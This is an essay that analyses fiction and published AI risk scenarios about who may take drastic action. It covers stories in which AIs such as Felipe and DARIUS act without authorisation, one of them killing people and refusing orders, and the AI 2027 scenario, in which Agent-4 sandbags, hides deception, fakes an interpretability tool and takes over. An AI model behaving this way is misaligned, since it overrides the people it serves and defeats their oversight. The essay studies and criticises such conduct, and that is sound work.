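Readers have seen what the Blight does, so they have little reason to doubt Pham. But Vinge also includes a false alarm, which is one of the bleakest parts of the book. The civilisations of the outer galaxy exchange news over a network that its users call the Net of a Million Lies, and a rumour spreads there that human beings are the Blight's agents. A group calling itself the Alliance for the Defence acts on the rumour and destroys Sjandra Kei, a human civilisation that has nothing to do with the Blight. The Alliance's fear of the Blight is reasonable, but the decision to attack should depend on how likely Sjandra Kei is to cause the catastrophe, and the Blight's existence is little evidence of that.

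In Eliezer Yudkowsky's web novella "Three Worlds Collide" (2009), nobody doubts the facts. A human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children and believe this is right. The Super Happy People are much more advanced, can't tolerate suffering, and openly plan to remove it from humans and the Babyeaters, changing themselves somewhat in return. The ship's leader, Akon, is ready to accept this plan. The Confessor, the officer who looks after the crew's sanity, carries the only stunner on board and is allowed to use it if somebody has a mental breakdown.

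The two endings differ in whom the Confessor stuns. In the first, which Yudkowsky calls the normal ending, he stuns the ship's pilot, and humanity accepts the change. In the second, the "true" ending, he stuns Akon, and the crew blow up a star with billions of people living around it to cut off the aliens' only route to the rest of humanity.

The break-even formula can't determine which of these endings is better. The aliens are telling the truth and do not mean to kill anybody, so *p* is close to 1 while the number of lives at stake may be zero. The characters disagree about whether losing pain, and whatever else depends on it, is a catastrophe worth billions of deaths to prevent. Readers can agree on every fact in the story and still disagree about whether the second ending is monstrous or heroic.

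### Keeping the doubt

Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite* (2025) is about people rather than AI, but it is the clearest example of a story that leaves the facts uncertain. A single missile will reach the United States in under twenty minutes, and nobody saw who launched it. A review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy institute, points out that the launch might be the work of a rogue officer or an accident, and that the warhead might not explode. A general argues that not retaliating would invite others to attack. The reviewer considers him misguided or bellicose, and sees nothing to gain from a nuclear response before anyone knows where the missile came from and why.

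The deadline in the film is partly an illusion. Retaliation can't save the city under the missile. Its only purpose could be to prevent later attacks, and it might provoke them. *Breaking Down A HOUSE OF DYNAMITE*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns to reduce such risks, adds that one missile couldn't destroy the American ability to strike back, so the president could wait until it landed. The film ends before showing what he decides or whether the warhead explodes. Some viewers felt cheated, but an explosion would have made the general look right because of something he didn't know at the time.

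*Fail-Safe* handles doubt differently, because the audience knows throughout that there is no war, while Grady never finds out. Viewers can see that a man who follows his training, reasons carefully and cares about his country can still destroy a city because of a fault in a machine. Stories of this kind rarely show a false alarm from the outside. Thrillers usually let the audience learn what the hero knows a little before the officials do, which makes the officials look slow or cowardly for asking questions. In *The Final Reckoning* and *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the threat is real, so even weeks of investigation would not show that the alarm was a mistake.

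### When the machine decides

In two short stories, an AI takes drastic action itself, and people argue afterwards about who is responsible. Pat Cadigan's *AI and the Trolley Problem* (Reactor, 2018) is set on an American research base in England, where an AI called Felipe Dos runs almost everything. Felipe takes over a drone from a training base in Utah, flies it fifty miles and blows up a ground control station where a pilot is running a real mission. The attack kills four people, and one of the two survivors will probably die. Felipe then refuses to talk to anyone but Helen Matthias, the base's specialist in machine ethics.

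Felipe explains that the mission was to support a raid on a terrorist hideout, with a 90 per cent chance that at least a dozen bystanders would be badly hurt or killed. Felipe compares this to the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle of whether to divert a runaway vehicle from five people towards one. Helen asks where the figures come from, and it tells her they are classified above her level.

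The break-even calculation casts some doubt on Felipe's answer. If the attack kills five people, is certain to stop the raid and saves twelve, the break-even probability is 42 per cent, well below Felipe's 90. But Felipe's twelve includes the injured. If only half of the twelve would have died, the break-even probability is 83 per cent. If the attack also had only an even chance of stopping the raid for good, the figure would be over 100 per cent, and no evidence could justify the attack. Felipe has a reason to worry about this. It says that disabling the mission drone would have been useless because the military would have found another, and the military can presumably find another control station too.

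When Helen objects that the terrorists will go on to kill many more people, Felipe answers that this isn't certain. It says the same about her claim that the soldiers are fighting people who want to kill them. Both answers are fair, but Felipe's own estimate isn't certain either, and it still treats that estimate as grounds for killing.

The characters never settle their argument about responsibility. Nobody had programmed Felipe to break into other systems, and Helen had not known that it had switched off some of its surveillance equipment. She orders it not to kill anyone on her side, and it replies that the order needs confirmation from the base commander, whose messages it has been refusing. It also wants an apology because a colleague rode one of its robots like a donkey. Helen eventually advises the commander to apologise, and tells her that if they ever do have a killer AI, they will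 have only themselves to blame. One reader commenting at Reactor replied that the base already has one and could hardly carry on as normal. The reader has a point, although Helen may only be stalling a machine that she doesn't know how to stop.

A short story on the web forum LessWrong, "A Kindness, or The Inevitable Consequence of Perfect Inference", is set in a hospital. Its narrator, Dr Schnauss, has lost his post as director of robotic surgery, and defends himself by adding comments to the hospital's official timeline of one night. The surgical system, DARIUS, works behind shielded walls, with one slow cable to a monitoring room. The main events are these:

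- At 02:38, DARIUS begins giving a donor pancreas to Patient A, who has severe diabetes.
- At 02:47, Dr Roe, who is on duty, hurries to the toilet and forgets to switch DARIUS to a mode that forbids it to make risky decisions.
- At 02:52, after A has had a seizure, DARIUS lowers A's chance of surviving a month to 31 per cent and asks the monitoring room to approve a new plan. Two minutes later, it asks again.
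- At 02:57, having had no answer, DARIUS starts to take the pancreas back out. It then begins removing half of A's healthy liver, to give both to Patient B, who has cancer.
- At 03:03, Roe returns and tries to cancel. DARIUS pauses, lists the survival chances and asks for confirmation. Roe telephones Schnauss, who at 03:07 says to let it continue.
- B wakes up in good condition at 03:20. A dies nine minutes later.

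Schnauss insists that DARIUS did not malfunction and that the best course of action is "a fact, not a decision". But his figures don't show that the new plan was best, because he never mentions A's chance of surviving the loss of a pancreas and half a liver. Without intervention, A's chance of surviving a month would have been 31 per cent and B's 53 per cent, so the expected number of survivors would have been 0.84. A's organs raised B's chance to 74 per cent, so the plan increased the expected number of survivors only if A's chance was still above 10 per cent.

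He also boasts that DARIUS's estimates were accurate to within 0.12 per cent on a test group of 10,000 patients. An average over ordinary patients is weak evidence about a patient whose organs the system has just removed, since the test group presumably included nobody like that.

By the time a human gets to decide, little choice remains. A's pancreas is on ice, A's liver is partly cut, and both patients will die if DARIUS stays idle. Schnauss is right that the odds then favoured B even more strongly, but that was only because of what DARIUS had done in the previous six minutes. Roe and Schnauss still had the authority to say no, and DARIUS respected it when they were there to use it, but saying no now had far worse consequences. Schnauss blames the managers, who wouldn't let DARIUS switch itself to the safer mode, and he cites the consent forms that both patients signed. Somebody could equally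 blame Roe for forgetting the switch, Schnauss for saying yes, or whoever decided that DARIUS could treat silence as permission.

### Who may act

The stories differ most in who has the authority, and how much time there is to question it:

| Story | Who acts | Evidence | Time to decide | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fail-Safe* (New York) | The president | A bomber is about to reach Moscow | Less than the flight to Moscow | No |
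| *The Andromeda Strain* (laboratory) | An automatic bomb, unless Hall stops it | Decaying seals | Minutes | No |
| *The Final Reckoning* | Hunt, with the president's support | The Entity controls most nuclear weapons | Three days | Partly, since the Entity survives on a drive |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Pham Nuwen | The Blight's conquests | Moments, after a long chase | No |
| "Three Worlds Collide" (second ending) | The Confessor and the crew | The aliens announce their plan | Hours | No |
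| *A House of Dynamite* | The president | One missile from an unknown source | Under 20 minutes | No |
| "AI and the Trolley Problem" | Felipe | Its own secret estimate | Before the drone strike | No |
| "A Kindness" | DARIUS, then Schnauss | Survival estimates | Five minutes before surgery changes course | Not once surgery is under way |

Hardly any of these acts can be undone, partly because disconnecting a system for a day and then switching it back on would make a weak ending. But the reversible steps in these stories, such as the bombers' waiting points and the cordon around Piedmont, are often the ones that work.

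Each institution also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. A bomber that receives no code returns home, whereas the bomb under Wildfire detonates and DARIUS starts surgery. Acting without an answer can make sense if an unnecessary action does much less harm than a missed catastrophe, as Wildfire's designers believed. That reasoning didn't apply to DARIUS, which was weighing one patient's life against another's and surely should have waited for an answer about taking a living person's liver.

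Writers can reasonably defend removing every doubt about the threat, because doing so isolates the question of authority. Since the facts in "Three Worlds Collide" are fixed, readers have to ask what entitles a ship's officer to stun his leader and help to kill billions of people. If the crew were unsure whether the aliens were lying, readers could spend the whole story on that instead. Cadigan's story and "A Kindness" might have been sharper on responsibility if their estimates had been beyond dispute, because nobody could then avoid the question by disputing the arithmetic.

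The defence works for a single decision, but less well for a rule about who may make such decisions, because whether a rule is good depends on how often the people it empowers will be wrong. Small risks add up across a fleet just as they do over a guard's many nights. Suppose fifty ships each have an officer who may blow up a star on his own judgement, and each officer has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a false alarm for a real one. If all fifty face a false alarm and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one star is destroyed needlessly. Yudkowsky's Confessor may have been right about the Super Happy People, but a fleet that gave every Confessor his powers would still destroy some stars by mistake.

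## Stories about who pays the cost

In "Three Worlds Collide", the crew blow up a star and kill billions of people who had no part in the decision, almost none of whom readers meet. Other writers centre the story on the person who bears this kind of moral cost, and they disagree about who is responsible for it.

### One life against seven

"The Cold Equations", published in the American magazine Astounding in August 1954, is Tom Godwin's most famous story, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Godwin, Tom*. Barton, a pilot, is flying a small emergency ship to take serum to six men with a deadly fever on the planet Woden. An hour after launch, a gauge shows body heat in the supply closet. The stowaway is Marilyn Cross, an eighteen-year-old who wants to see her brother and expects to pay a fine. But the ship carries barely enough fuel for its planned weight. If she stays, it will crash, killing her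 and Barton, and the six men will die without the serum. Regulations require the pilot to jettison any stowaway "immediately following discovery". Marilyn writes to her family, speaks to her brother by radio and goes into the air lock.

In Tom Godwin's *The Cold Equations*, Marilyn would die whatever Barton did, so killing her saves seven people and deprives her of only the last part of the flight. Few readers would want him to let all eight die. Whether anyone wronged her is a separate question, and the narrator insists that nobody did. She broke a human rule, but the penalty comes from a physical law. An amount *h* of fuel will land a ship of mass *m*, but not one of mass *m* plus *x*, and Marilyn is *x*. An introduction in Strange Horizons treats this passage as the core of the story, which the editor David Hartwell held up as an icon of "hard" science fiction.

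Godwin's plot partly contradicts the narrator. Barton breaks a regulation by reducing the ship's braking, and the computers then calculate that Marilyn can stay aboard for another hour. Physics required her to leave before the heavy braking began, but only the regulation required her to leave at once. If the stowaway had been a man, Barton would have obeyed the regulation and put him out of the ship within a minute. The man would have lost his last hour, and any chance to call home, because the regulation was stricter than the fuel supply required.

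### Omelas and its answers

In Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), a city lives well because one child suffers. The people of Omelas keep the child locked in a closet, hungry, filthy and frightened, and a single kind word to it would break the bargain that makes them happy. Every adult knows this, and most learn to live with it, but a few leave the city for good.

Unlike Marilyn, this victim could be saved if somebody opened the door, but everyone else would then suffer. Le Guin took the idea from Fyodor Dostoevsky and the philosopher William James, who had asked whether a person would accept happiness for many if it required the misery of one innocent. Fenton-Hathaway (2017) describes what she changed. The people of Omelas accepted the bargain long ago, so each citizen has to decide what to do about an arrangement that already exists.

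The people of Omelas decide without knowing much about the bargain. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Ursula Le Guin's “The Ones who Walk Away from Omelas”* (2022) points out that Le Guin never says who the bargain was made with, or what the city was like before. Her narrator is sure that the prosperity would end the day the child went free, but that could mean famine or just a town with ordinary troubles. In the second case, the child suffers so that people who would have had decent lives can have wonderful ones, which is much harder to defend than saving seven people from certain death.

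N. K. Jemisin's *The Ones Who Stay and Fight* (2018) describes a kinder city. Nobody in Um-Helat goes hungry, and nobody thinks that some people matter less than others. Its people can listen to broadcasts from our world, where many do think so, but the law forbids it because the idea spreads. When a man listens and shares what he heard, officials whom the narrator calls social workers kill him and quarantine his young daughter. If she cooperates, they will explain why he had to die, and she will grow up to be one of them.

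The narrator says the father knew the penalty and accepted it. The daughter was too young for anyone to have warned her. When she threatens revenge, the social workers take her anger as a symptom because they think a healthy citizen would have asked for the reason. By that standard, nobody can object strongly to a killing without appearing infected. The same officials make the diagnosis, carry out the sentence and look after the orphan, so a mistaken diagnosis would probably go unnoticed.

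Jemisin's narrator ends by telling the reader not to walk away, because leaving does nothing for the child. Jemisin has said that people are wrong to read leaving as Le Guin's answer, and that Le Guin wanted people to repair their society, especially when they have nowhere else to go.

Isabel J. Kim tries a more violent answer in "Why Don't We Just Kill the Kid in the Omelas Hole" (2024). Intruders break in and kill the child, and in a line that *Three variations on Omelas* quotes, "all the lights went out in Omelas: click, click, click." The city puts another child in the hole, someone kills that one too, and the killings continue. Visitors go home thankful that they don't live in such a terrible place. After the fourth death, the authorities catch the killer, who wants to hurry the system towards collapse. Four children have died in an attempt to end an arrangement that used to have one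 victim at a time. The killer's plan assumes that the city will give up before it runs out of children, and nothing in the city's behaviour supports that.

### When the prisoner is the victim

In "Ship in a Bottle", a 1993 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the character who suffers is a computer program, Professor Moriarty. He began as the villain in a Sherlock Holmes game on the holodeck, a room that simulates people and places. In an earlier episode, the ship's computer made him clever enough to understand what he was. Captain Picard put him into storage and promised that researchers would look for a way to let him live outside. Four years later, a crew member wakes him by accident. Moriarty says he was conscious for some of that time, and nobody has found a way to let him out.

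Moriarty traps Picard in a simulation of the ship, takes control of the real one and demands freedom for himself and the woman he loves. Picard saves the crew by tricking him in return. Moriarty happily believes that he and the woman have left in a shuttle, but they are living in a simulation inside a small memory device, with enough material for a lifetime of adventures.

Whether Picard wronged Moriarty depends on what makes a life go well. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. He thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. If Nozick was right, Moriarty has lost something important without knowing it. Picard has a reasonable defence, since Moriarty had taken hostages and nobody could give him what he wanted. But because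 Moriarty doesn't know he is confined, he can't ask anyone to review his case.

In Greg Egan's *Crystal Nights* (2008), the victims are beings that Daniel Cliff, a technology billionaire, simulates inside a crystal in order to evolve an AI. According to a plot summary, he tries to recruit a researcher, Julie Dehghani, who refuses because the beings would suffer and die along the way. He replies that somebody with worse intentions could create an AI first, which is also how the team in *The Policy* justified carrying on. Cliff goes ahead without her, and the beings eventually escape his control. One of the reviewers collected in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009) wrote that "we can't help but cheer", though the same escape would be the catastrophe in a story told from the guards' side.

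The short story "Lena" (2021), by the pseudonymous writer qntm, imitates an encyclopedia article and has hardly any plot and no escape. Its subject is MMAcevedo, the first working scan of a human brain, which researchers made in 2031 from a graduate student, Miguel Acevedo. *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (Mercator, 2023) follows the scan from early popularity to overuse and obsolescence. The fictional article explains in a neutral tone which jobs the copy does well, how to keep it willing to work and how soon a heavy workload damages its mind. Acevedo comes to want every copy deleted, but the courts decide that he has no right to control them. By the time of the article, the copies have lived through more than 150 billion years of experience in total. A single decision to allow copying has produced more victims than any other disaster in these stories, except perhaps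 the star.

The writers tell us that these minds have experiences, but outside fiction there is no agreed test for that. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in "A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences" (2015) that anyone who gives an artificial being less consideration than a human must name a relevant difference between them, and that being designed or made of silicon isn't one. They add that its makers might owe it more than they owe a human stranger because, like parents, they are responsible for its existence and for much of its condition. The argument applies only to beings with a mental life like ours, so it gives clearer grounds for condemning Cliff than for condemning the owner of a chess program.

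Mercator compares MMAcevedo with today's generative AI models. The comparison fits how people use both, as tools they can copy and discard, but it fits their moral status less well. MMAcevedo has whatever Acevedo's brain had, so anyone who thinks Acevedo could suffer has a strong reason to think MMAcevedo can too. A language model learned from text people wrote, including complaints by people and fictional robots, so its own complaint would be weak evidence that it suffers.

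A being with full moral status may still have to stay confined. Health officials can isolate a traveller who has a dangerous infection but has done nothing wrong. In return, they owe the traveller decent conditions, honest information, regular reviews and release when the danger is over, a principle known in public health ethics as reciprocity. By that standard, Picard may have been right to confine Moriarty but wrong to leave him without any review. Finch may have been right to limit the Machine, but he owed it a search for something less drastic than erasing it every night. Doubt about whether a system can suffer is a reason to take the less burdensome of these precautions, such as not tormenting it for convenience and recording how staff treat it. It is a much weaker reason to release the system, because the people outside certainly can suffer.

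### A bureaucracy for it

The SCP Foundation is a website where volunteers have written fiction together since 2008. It shares its name with the fictional secret organisation they write about, which finds dangerous objects and creatures, some of them intelligent, and confines them. Most entries look like case files, with the containment procedures first and the reasons for them later.

The Foundation harms several groups of people. It uses "D-class" staff, usually convicts and often from death row, for experiments that may kill them. In some entries it also kills the survivors every month, though other writers leave that out. It gives witnesses drugs that erase their memories. In SCP-231, one of the best-known entries, staff must repeatedly put a captive girl through a procedure too cruel to describe in the file, because it is supposed to prevent a catastrophe. Unlike the people of Omelas,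 who only had to keep a door shut, these employees have to hurt the victim themselves, which harms them too. Secrecy may protect the public from panic, but it also means that hardly any of the people harmed can complain, since they are dead, locked up or unable to remember.

The Foundation has an Ethics Committee, and the volunteers disagree about how much power it has. In some stories the staff joke about it as a name on a form, and in others it can overrule the people who run the organisation. The site has no official canon, so neither version is the true one, but the disagreement is a reminder that an outsider can learn very little from the fact that a committee exists. They would want to know whether it has ever stopped a procedure, whether it hears from the D-class staff and the prisoners, and who can dismiss its members.

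### Who removed the safety margin

The main objection to "The Cold Equations" is that Godwin's choices cause the tragedy, not the equations. Cory Doctorow (2014), in *Cold Equations and Moral Hazard*, argues that Godwin arranged everything the conclusion depends on, then presented the result as a law of nature. Godwin decided that the ship had no autopilot that could land it, so Barton couldn't sacrifice himself instead. He also made the fever fatal and set a schedule for the serum that left no time for a rescue.

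There is good evidence that the ending was a choice. Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight* reports that Barton finds a way to keep Marilyn alive in Godwin's original version, and that John W. Campbell, the editor of Astounding, asked for her death. Campbell sent the story back three times, as File 770's *A Fresh Look at “Cold Equations”* also reports. Readers have been looking for a way to save her ever since. The critic Damon Knight listed things Barton could have thrown overboard, and in Don Sakers's story written in response, the pilot cuts off his own legs and the stowaway's, expecting that doctors can regrow them.

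Doctorow's larger complaint is that the story presents the pilot and the organisation he serves as victims of circumstance alongside Marilyn, so nobody asks why they rely on a ship with so little room for error. He calls this moral hazard, meaning a rule that encourages people to behave badly. If an emergency is never the time to assign blame, those who caused it have a reason to keep it going. He finds the same pattern in Robert Heinlein's novel *Farnham's Freehold* (1964). Doctorow writes that lifeboat rules are "an awfully good deal for lifeboat captains", and the novel's hero, who runs a nuclear shelter, answers disagreement by invoking them and patting his gun.

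He gets two details wrong. He says the ship has no fuel reserve, but Godwin gives it a "meager surplus" for bad atmospheric conditions. He also complains that nobody asks why the explorers had no medicine of their own, but Godwin explains that a tornado destroyed their supply.

But other details make his case stronger. The regulation about stowaways exists because the fleet already knows that people stow away. When Barton reports Marilyn, the records clerk asks whether to use "the gray card, of course", the form for her death, and wants the time of execution. Yet she got on board by walking through a door when nobody was looking, past a sign that told unauthorised people to keep out but didn't warn them that they would die. The fleet hasn't put a guard on the door or had anyone check the closet before launch.

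Simple arithmetic shows how an organisation could end up there. Suppose a guard and a search cost 100 credits per flight, and one flight in 1,000 would otherwise carry a stowaway. The fleet would then spend 100,000 credits for each life it saved. If a dead stowaway costs it nothing, skipping the search always saves money. If it owed each family more than 100,000 credits, searching would be cheaper. The two cases differ only in what the fleet owes for a death, while the fuel equation and the break-even calculation that Barton faces in flight stay the same.

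### The ticking bomb

*The cold equations of ethics*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, discusses whether Doctorow's point also applies to the emergencies philosophers invent. The most disputed example is the ticking bomb, in which the police hold a man who has hidden a bomb in a city. He won't say where it is, and torture would make him talk in time. Many people who hate torture say they would allow it in this case.

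Henry Shue, in "Torture" (1978), admitted that he could see no way to deny that torture is permissible in a case exactly like the one described. But he warned that artificial cases make bad ethics, and he wanted torture to stay illegal, so that anyone who thought the case had really arisen would have to defend the decision in court. His later essay "Torture in Dreamland" (2006) objects that the example gives interrogators things they hardly ever have, such as certainty that they are holding the right man and that he will tell the truth promptly. It also objects that the example leaves out things real torture needs, including people who have practised it.

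Even if each assumption is likely, the combination may not be. Suppose there are five: the bomb exists, this man knows where it is, he will talk, he will talk in time, and nothing gentler would work. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The interrogators would be torturing someone without the promised justification about two times out of three.

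David Luban made the political side of the argument in "Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb" (2005). A person who accepts torture in the imaginary case has given up the absolute ban, and can then argue only about how many lives and how much certainty are enough. To have a skilled torturer ready in an emergency, a government must arrange training, premises, doctors and legal advice beforehand. This creates an institution whose staff will look for more prisoners to torture, including some who may know nothing. The government is therefore deciding whether to maintain a practice, although the imaginary case makes the decision look like one desperate act.

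The regulation in "The Cold Equations" covers every stowaway on every ship and requires pilots to kill them at once. Readers who agree that Barton had no choice may feel they have approved the regulation, but he was able to let Marilyn live for an extra hour, which shows that it was badly written. SCP-231 could mislead readers in the same way if those who accept the procedure for one girl also accept an organisation with the staff and secrecy to use it on others.

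### What a rigged story is good for

Defenders of simplified cases reply that stipulating the facts lets readers consider a principle on its own, much as it lets them consider the question of authority in "Three Worlds Collide". A reader who is certain that the child's suffering makes everybody else in Omelas happy, and still thinks it wrong, learns that their objection doesn't depend on whether the bargain works. But that doesn't justify applying the same answer to a real institution, where the benefits may be in doubt.

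One reader of Doctorow's essay objected that the same charge would apply to *Hamlet*. Another suspected some contrivance in Doctorow's own novel *Little Brother*, and thought the problem was the lesson rather than the contrivance. That seems partly right. Contrivance does the most damage when the author also tells readers that nobody arranged the outcome, as Godwin's narrator does when he insists that no human being could have changed it. *On Needless Cruelty in SF* (2019) suggests that fans and editors love Godwin's story because it seems to justify doing terrible things out of necessity. That may be true of some of them, but others probably like the story because it upsets them.

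Other stories draw attention to how the dilemma is rigged. Le Guin's narrator describes a happy city, asks whether the reader believes in it, and introduces the child only when the answer seems to be no. Typebar Magazine's *Three Walks Back to Omelas* concludes that the child is a prop, and an accusation against readers who can't imagine happiness unless somebody else suffers for it. On this view, people who debate whether the bargain is worthwhile, including Kim, have missed the point. This reading fits the order of the narration, though accepting it means playing down how carefully Le Guin describes the child's fear of two mops. Jemisin uses the same device to mock the reader, asking whether the killing has finally made her utopia realistic enough. In "Lena", the neutral encyclopedic voice closes off certain questions, and readers gradually notice which ones.

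### Four questions for the inquest

One of Doctorow's readers proposed a sequel to "The Cold Equations" about the inquest into Marilyn's death. An inquest would go back to a time before the launch, when there were still other options, and its questions work for any story in which somebody has to suffer for the good of the rest:

- Who designed the situation? In particular, did they benefit from it, and did they expect to pay if it went wrong?
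- Which options had someone closed before the story began? Some may have been impossible, and others only expensive.
- Who was consulted? Learning about a rule is different from having a say in it, and the victim may have had neither.
- Who answers afterwards? Somebody should have to explain the decision to people with the power to punish, compensate or change the rule.

| Story | Who designed it | Options closed beforehand | Who had a say | Who answers |
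|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Cold Equations" | The fleet | A guarded door, a search, more spare fuel | Commanders, not passengers | Nobody; a clerk files a card |
| "Omelas" | Unknown | Any kindness to the child | The adults, if only by staying or leaving | Nobody |
| "The Ones Who Stay and Fight" | The city | A trial, parole, debate | The social workers | The social workers, to one another |
| "Ship in a Bottle" | Picard, at the end | A life outside the computer | Moriarty, until Picard deceives him | Nobody, since the victim doesn't know |
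| "Crystal Nights" | Cliff | Slower research without mass death | Dehghani, whom Cliff ignores | Nobody with power over Cliff |
| "Lena" | Researchers, then courts and users | Deleting the copies | Acevedo, at first | Nobody |

These questions help in deciding what anyone owes Marilyn's parents and whether the next ship should fly under the same rule. Barton should probably still do what he does, whoever left the door unguarded, because the ship is already in flight and the fuel is running down.

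Inquests can also clear people. No one caused the tornado that destroyed the serum on Woden, and if the explorers had kept their medicine in several buildings and still lost it all, an inquest could reasonably find that they were unlucky. Omelas is a harder case because the people who made the bargain are unknown and perhaps long dead. But its citizens choose every day to keep the door locked, so an inquest could still call many people to testify.

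## Scenarios written by people who work on AI risk

Some people who work on AI risk write scenarios, which are dated, step-by-step accounts of a possible future, and publish them so that others can argue with them. These stories try to explain how an institution ends up in a position like that of the fleet in "The Cold Equations," which left the door unguarded for reasons Tom Godwin never has to give.

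The best known of these scenarios is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story starts in mid-2025 and has footnotes, appendices and separate papers on questions such as how fast computing power will grow. Many of its steps include specific numbers. In early 2026, for example, AI makes the leading company's progress on algorithms 50 per cent faster, and by June 2027 ten times faster. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision-makers in an invented crisis, and took comments from more than 100 people. They planned prizes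 for the best alternative scenarios.

Unlike novels such as *Neuromancer*, *AI 2027* is explicitly meant to be accurate. It points to a scenario that Kokotajlo, one of its authors, wrote in August 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents it as the promised sequel to that scenario. Kokotajlo got many things wrong in the earlier scenario, but he predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million more than a year before ChatGPT. That is a good record for a single attempt, though people would probably have forgotten it if it had gone badly.

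### The road to the vote

In AI 2027, the leading company is OpenBrain, an invented American company, and its main foreign rival is DeepCent, a Chinese one. OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-4, mainly to speed up its own research. In January 2027, its safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. The company decides not to release it and tells only a small group, including a few dozen officials. China steals Agent-2 the following month.

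After the theft, the government worries mostly about spies. By May, OpenBrain's staff need security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, in case they become whistleblowers. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain defines deployment as release outside the company, so the institute isn't told about models used only internally. In August, the company and the government agree on a system for shutting down datacentres in an emergency if "anything suspicious" turns up there.

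Agent-4 arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies, each thinking at about 50 times human speed, and relies on them for its cybersecurity. Agent-4 is misaligned, because its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and often couldn't distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. It doesn't try to escape, because if people keep trusting it, it will get to design its successor, Agent-5, and it plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

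Researchers then notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety tasks when they add random noise to its workings, as though it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover, sometimes when its work gives it no reason to have them. Despite these warning signs, nobody uses the shutdown system. The safety team has to argue for a pause in a series of tense meetings, and the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

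In October, someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. People outside the small circle can examine the problem only after a leak of the kind that OpenBrain had fired people to prevent.

Committee members could reasonably disagree about what they hear. Suppose a member initially puts the chance that Agent-4 is working against the company at 10 per cent, and thinks each of the two signs is four times as likely if that is true as if it is false. If the signs are independent, the chance rises to 64 per cent. But if one harmless quirk would explain both, the second sign adds nothing and the chance is about 31 per cent. The probes are prone to false alarms, and Agent-4's job includes research on deceptive AI, so a harmless explanation isn't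 absurd.

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to continue using Agent-4 in one and to slow down in the other. Two members changing their minds would reverse either result.

### What the two endings assume

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs stop. The committee concludes that the fixes worked, but Agent-4 has only become more careful. Later, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Each month without trouble makes the committee more confident, though it should hardly change their minds, because a patient deceiver would also cause no trouble while it waited.

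In the AI Futures Project's "slowdown" ending, the committee has no better evidence on the day of the vote, but slowing down lets OpenBrain gather it. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in several dozen outside experts, and asks isolated copies the same questions about their past research. The copies contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Eleanor's team in *The Policy* avoided this kind of outside examination. It works here only because questioning exposes Agent-4's lies, and the AI Futures Project says in a footnote that it is very plausible that nobody would catch such scheming.

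The two endings also treat delay differently. In the race ending, China offers large concessions for a treaty, partly because its own researchers have frightened its leader, but the American president refuses because America is winning. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its lead but recovers because the president merges the trailing American companies into the project. This raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, while China has about 10 per cent. America can therefore recover from the delay because it has far more chips than China and its companies are willing to merge. China's leaders also make a convenient mistake by ordering DeepCent to adopt a quick safety method that doesn't work.

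By 2029, an ordinary citizen would struggle to tell which ending they were in. In both, the economy booms, officials rely on AI for advice, and America and China agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one called Consensus-1. In the race ending, this treaty is really a bargain between two misaligned AIs, and Consensus-1 wipes out humanity in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the American AI, Safer-4, is loyal and tells the White House what it has agreed to. But OpenBrain had gambled by going ahead with Safer-4 based on tests that AIs had mostly written, while some people begged for more time, and the scenario simply assumes that the gamble paid off.

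In the race ending, officials keep their titles but get used to accepting the AI's recommendations, without anyone deciding to hand over power. In the slowdown ending, a small group of people stays in control. The committee grows to 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the president. Its members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes secret plotting harder, and enough of them vote to give both parties the same help in the 2028 election. The public doesn't know that the AI it uses has instructions to make people think better of AI. When the opposition candidate says Congress should control the system, the vice president answers that Congress would be too slow.

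The authors endorse the decision to slow down, but say the rest of this ending is not a recommendation. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes the same group's July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task) until 2040 by slowing research, making companies disclose more, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Spreading power is nearly the opposite of the merger that rescues OpenBrain.

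### Other scenarios

Other scenarios give committees much less attention. In "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, a researcher runs a routine experiment. The resulting AI has read about rogue AIs online and works out that it would score best by behaving like one. It escapes before anyone has to decide what to do about it. Gwern links many of the steps to real research papers, so readers can check the research behind them even if they doubt the scenario as a whole.

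Joshua Clymer's "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" (2025) is closer to AI 2027. A company in a race builds an AI whose reasoning people can no longer read, and it eventually helps start a war between countries that might have stopped the AI.

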